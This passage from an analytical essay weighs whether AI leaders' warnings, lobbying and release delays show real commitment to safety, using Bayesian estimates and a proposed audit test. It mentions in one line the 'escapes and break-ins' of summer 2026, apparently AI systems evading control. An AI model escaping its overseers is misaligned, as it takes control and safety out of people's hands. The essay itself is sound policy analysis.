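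A better test for a start-up is to compare what its founder said before and after it had something to sell. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman was calling superhuman AI a threat to humanity. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a great success, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". His essay "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024) didn't mention extinction, and the only downside it specified was disruption to jobs. His warnings became milder as OpenAI had more to sell, which is the opposite of what one would expect if warnings attracted customers.

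Altman may have used warnings about the danger to win early support and dropped them once customers mattered more, or he may have sincerely changed his mind. The record up to 2024 fits both explanations. The first fits 2026 less well, because he returned to stronger warnings when OpenAI was selling more than ever. The escapes and break-ins of that summer are a simpler explanation for his return to those warnings.

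Critics also point to the timing. Tech Trenches lists several warnings in 2026 that came close to a product launch or a financing event. For example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote the essay "When AI builds itself" three days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. But AI companies have so many launches and deals that most dates are close to one. If a company has 12 such events a year, evenly spaced, then 12 × 21 = 252 days, or 69 percent of the year, are within ten days of an event. Three warnings on random dates would all fall within those periods about a third of the time (0.69³ ≈ 0.33). Tech Trenches concedes elsewhere that "intentions are the one thing a timeline cannot show you", and it does not claim to have proved that anyone chose the dates to coincide with these events.

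### Are they a bid for favourable rules?

Vance's "Trojan horse" remark expresses a different suspicion, that companies ask for regulation because they expect to benefit from it. Established firms in many industries have supported rules that new competitors could hardly afford to follow.

The suspicion has some support. The law Amodei proposed in November would require government testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a new model to build the next one. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares can easily afford this, while a challenger would face the same costs with far less money. The law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small companies. But it would still burden the few about to catch up with Anthropic, which are the competitors Anthropic has most reason to fear.

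Anthropic's private lobbying is more revealing than its public proposal. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state laws with any federal law weaker than the company's proposed framework. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Amodei's November proposal would give regulators far wider powers to block a model.

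The draft is evidence that Anthropic wanted lighter rules than its public statements implied, but it isn't conclusive, because a company may draft a weak bill when it thinks Congress won't pass a strong one. Within days of the draft leaking, an Anthropic policy lead also said the company would revise the section on state laws, though outsiders can't tell whether it would have done so without the leak.

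OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. This fits poorly with the suspicion that AI companies want regulation to keep out competitors, since a demanding law should have appealed to companies with that motive. Their opposition also makes it harder to treat the industry as a single lobby.

A company might ask for regulation out of public spirit, to hurt its competitors, or to get the relief from competitive pressure that Bueno de Mesquita described to UChicago Harris. A company that wanted this relief would benefit from regulation and might also be right to ask for it.

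Outsiders can best distinguish these motives when a proposed rule would hurt its sponsor more than its rivals. A company that only wanted protection from competition would oppose that rule. Pachocki's limit on perplexity, which OpenAI would probably reach before Microsoft, is close to such a rule but isn't yet binding. Private drafts, lobbying records and votes on amendments are also better evidence than speeches, because companies produce them for people who can tell a useful law from a symbolic one.

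### From a delay to a motive

A delay is harder to fake than a warning, but it is also harder to interpret. The same postponement could result from fear of a catastrophe, a disappointing model, a shortage of chips or legal advice. Company records could usually separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A failed test or missing safeguard before the decision, and work on it during the delay | A release without the safeguard |
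| Weak performance | Low scores, then more training to raise them | Scores that already met the company's target |
| Scarce computing power | A late delivery of chips, or a decision to use them for customers | Reserved chips left idle |
| Legal caution | Advice from lawyers or a request from officials just before the decision | A decision that came before either |

Counting delayed products can mistake an effort to speed up for restraint. *AI Roundup 147*, a newsletter from December 2025, describes two postponements with different motives. OpenAI was reportedly shelving advertising, shopping agents and an assistant called Pulse in order to speed up, as part of Altman's "code red". Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer reasoning, after delays for safety evaluations, which suggests that it accepted the wait for the sake of safety.

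Several explanations can also be true at once. Suppose a developer needs three more weeks to finish its safeguards and five weeks to get the chips for its next training run. It waits five weeks and can honestly announce that it used the time for safety. But it would have waited just as long without the safety work, so safety caused none of the delay. Measuring restraint requires comparing the actual start date with the date the developer would have started if safety had not been a concern.

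Outsiders rarely know when a company planned to start training, and they didn't in Anthropic's case. Even if the planned date is genuine, measuring from it can overstate the effect of a safety decision. If a company usually starts training four weeks later than planned, a six-week "safety delay" probably added only about two weeks. A record of earlier planned and actual start dates would show how much of a delay was ordinary lateness.

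How a company uses its staff is a partial check on its stated motives. Mathur reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including senior team leaders, were to follow. The company's explanation accounts for these moves better than a simple shortage of chips does. But pretraining staff may also have less to do between large runs, so when they return will matter.

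### Decisions without a single author

Even complete records of a delay might not reveal the chief executive's motives, because chief executives don't decide alone. Directors, safety committees, cloud providers and governments can all delay a release. Suppose each of three people can block a release, and each independently does so 20 percent of the time. The chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. A delay then shows only that somebody objected, and that person may not be the chief executive whose public statements are being studied.

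Leaders also explain their decisions after learning how they turned out. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, but Amodei wrote only in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. He may be right about the loss, but a forecaster needs to know what he expected in February, and a memo from that month would be better evidence of that than his later account. Testimony in Musk's lawsuit has the same problem, because witnesses were recalling events more than two years old after everyone knew how the dispute had ended.

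Companies also choose which decisions to publicise. A developer has good reason to announce six extra weeks of testing and to keep quiet about a three-week cut. Suppose a company makes 20 decisions about pace in a year, 5 to slow down and 15 to speed up. If it announces 4 of the slowdowns and outsiders learn about 1 of the decisions to speed up, then 80 percent of the decisions they know about are slowdowns, compared with 25 percent of all 20.

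In simple models of verifiable disclosure, listeners assume that a silent company has bad news, because a company with good news would always publish it. This reasoning depends on listeners knowing that there was something to disclose. If the public never learns that a company planned six weeks of testing, nobody will notice when it does only three. Requiring developers to publish the planned and actual length of every safety test would solve much of this problem.

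### How much to change one's mind

A rough calculation shows how much evidence a warning or a delay provides. *Signaling*, a reference page from LessWrong, defines a signal as an action that is more likely, or less burdensome, if the information it conveys is true. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much more likely the action is if the information is true than if it is false.

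Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer would or would not bear a large cost to slow down. Call a developer that would bear it "committed". Suppose also that 90 percent of committed developers warn about catastrophe, along with 70 percent of the others. After a warning, the probability that the developer is committed is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 56 percent.

The warning hardly changes the observer's mind, because most uncommitted developers would have given it too. A delay that 40 percent of committed developers would choose, and only 10 percent of the others, is much better evidence. The same calculation gives the other rows, each of which starts again from even odds:

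| What the observer sees | How often committed developers do it | How often others do it | Probability of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| No warning | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| A costly delay | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| A delay that also pleases investors | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| No delay | 60% | 90% | 40% |

A delay that investors like is barely better evidence of concern than a warning, because many developers without any special concern would choose it too. The strength of Anthropic's six-week delay as evidence therefore depends on how many such developers would have done the same. The rise in Anthropic's shares doesn't show how many would have, but it is a reason not to use the 10 percent figure without further evidence.

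With these numbers, silence is more informative than a warning, because warnings are common in both groups. This holds only if developers are free to speak. A developer whose government restricts its contact with the media, as DeepSeek's reportedly does, may be silent whatever its leaders think, in which case its silence is not evidence of their views.

The observer's initial estimate matters too. Someone who first puts the chance of commitment at 20 percent will raise it only to 50 percent after the costly delay. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same delay and still disagree about the company's commitment.

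False claims weaken the evidence further. If another 10 percent of uncommitted developers would announce a delay that never happened, the comparison becomes 40 percent against 20, and the probability that the developer is committed falls from 80 to 67 percent. So the unseen November date matters even to someone who thinks Anthropic is probably telling the truth.

It is also wrong to treat a warning and a costly delay as independent evidence, because a company that delays a model will usually explain the delay with a warning. The warning may therefore add nothing to what the observer already knows from the delay. If the two were independent within each group, seeing both would give a probability of 84 percent.

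### A fair test

All these percentages are invented because nobody has collected the records needed to estimate them. A fair test would require collecting the evidence before anyone knew how the decisions turned out.

Researchers would first gather everything each leader said about catastrophic risk in a given period. They would remove names, products and references to particular delays, because a scorer who knows that a company delayed a model may find more worry in its leader's earlier words. At least two people would then independently score each statement on how likely the speaker thinks a catastrophe is, who the speaker thinks should slow down and under what conditions. Some remarks are too famous to disguise, so scorers should mark any they recognise. The researchers should also report how far the scorers agree beyond chance. If the scorers agree on 80 percent of statements and would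 agree on 50 percent by luck, they have achieved (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 60 percent, of the possible improvement over chance.

Each developer would also file its planned dates for pretraining, internal deployment and release with an outsider, such as an auditor. It could keep the dates secret by publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if the company later changed the document. The company would have to file one plan per quarter and eventually reveal every plan, because otherwise it could file several and reveal only the one that made it look most patient.

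A developer might still file dates with the auditor that were too early, so that ordinary delays looked like restraint. The auditor could compare these dates with chip reservations, staffing plans and forecasts for investors. A company that gave its auditor a November date and its chip supplier a January one would need to explain the difference.

The researchers would also keep a dated log of accidents, rivals' releases, chip shortages and orders from governments. Without the log, they could not separate the effect of a leader's views from the effect of an accident.

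Forecasters would then write down the probability of each delay twice, once knowing only the circumstances and once with the scored statements as well. A Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, measures how well they did. Suppose there are ten decisions and three delays. A forecaster who knows only the circumstances gives each delay a 30 percent chance, so her score is

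(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.21.

After reading the statements, she gives four of the decisions 60 percent and the other six 10 percent. If all three delays are among the four, she scores

(3 × 0.4² + 1 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.09.

A lower score is better, so the statements helped her predict the decisions. But with only ten decisions, the improvement could easily be luck, and there are so few frontier developers that the test would have to run for years to tell.

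A good score would show that statements predict delays, but not why leaders chose to delay. To help infer their motives, the auditor should record before each decision how much a delay would cost the company and whether its investors would welcome one. Voluntary delays that were expensive and unpopular with investors would be the best evidence that a developer is willing to slow down for safety.
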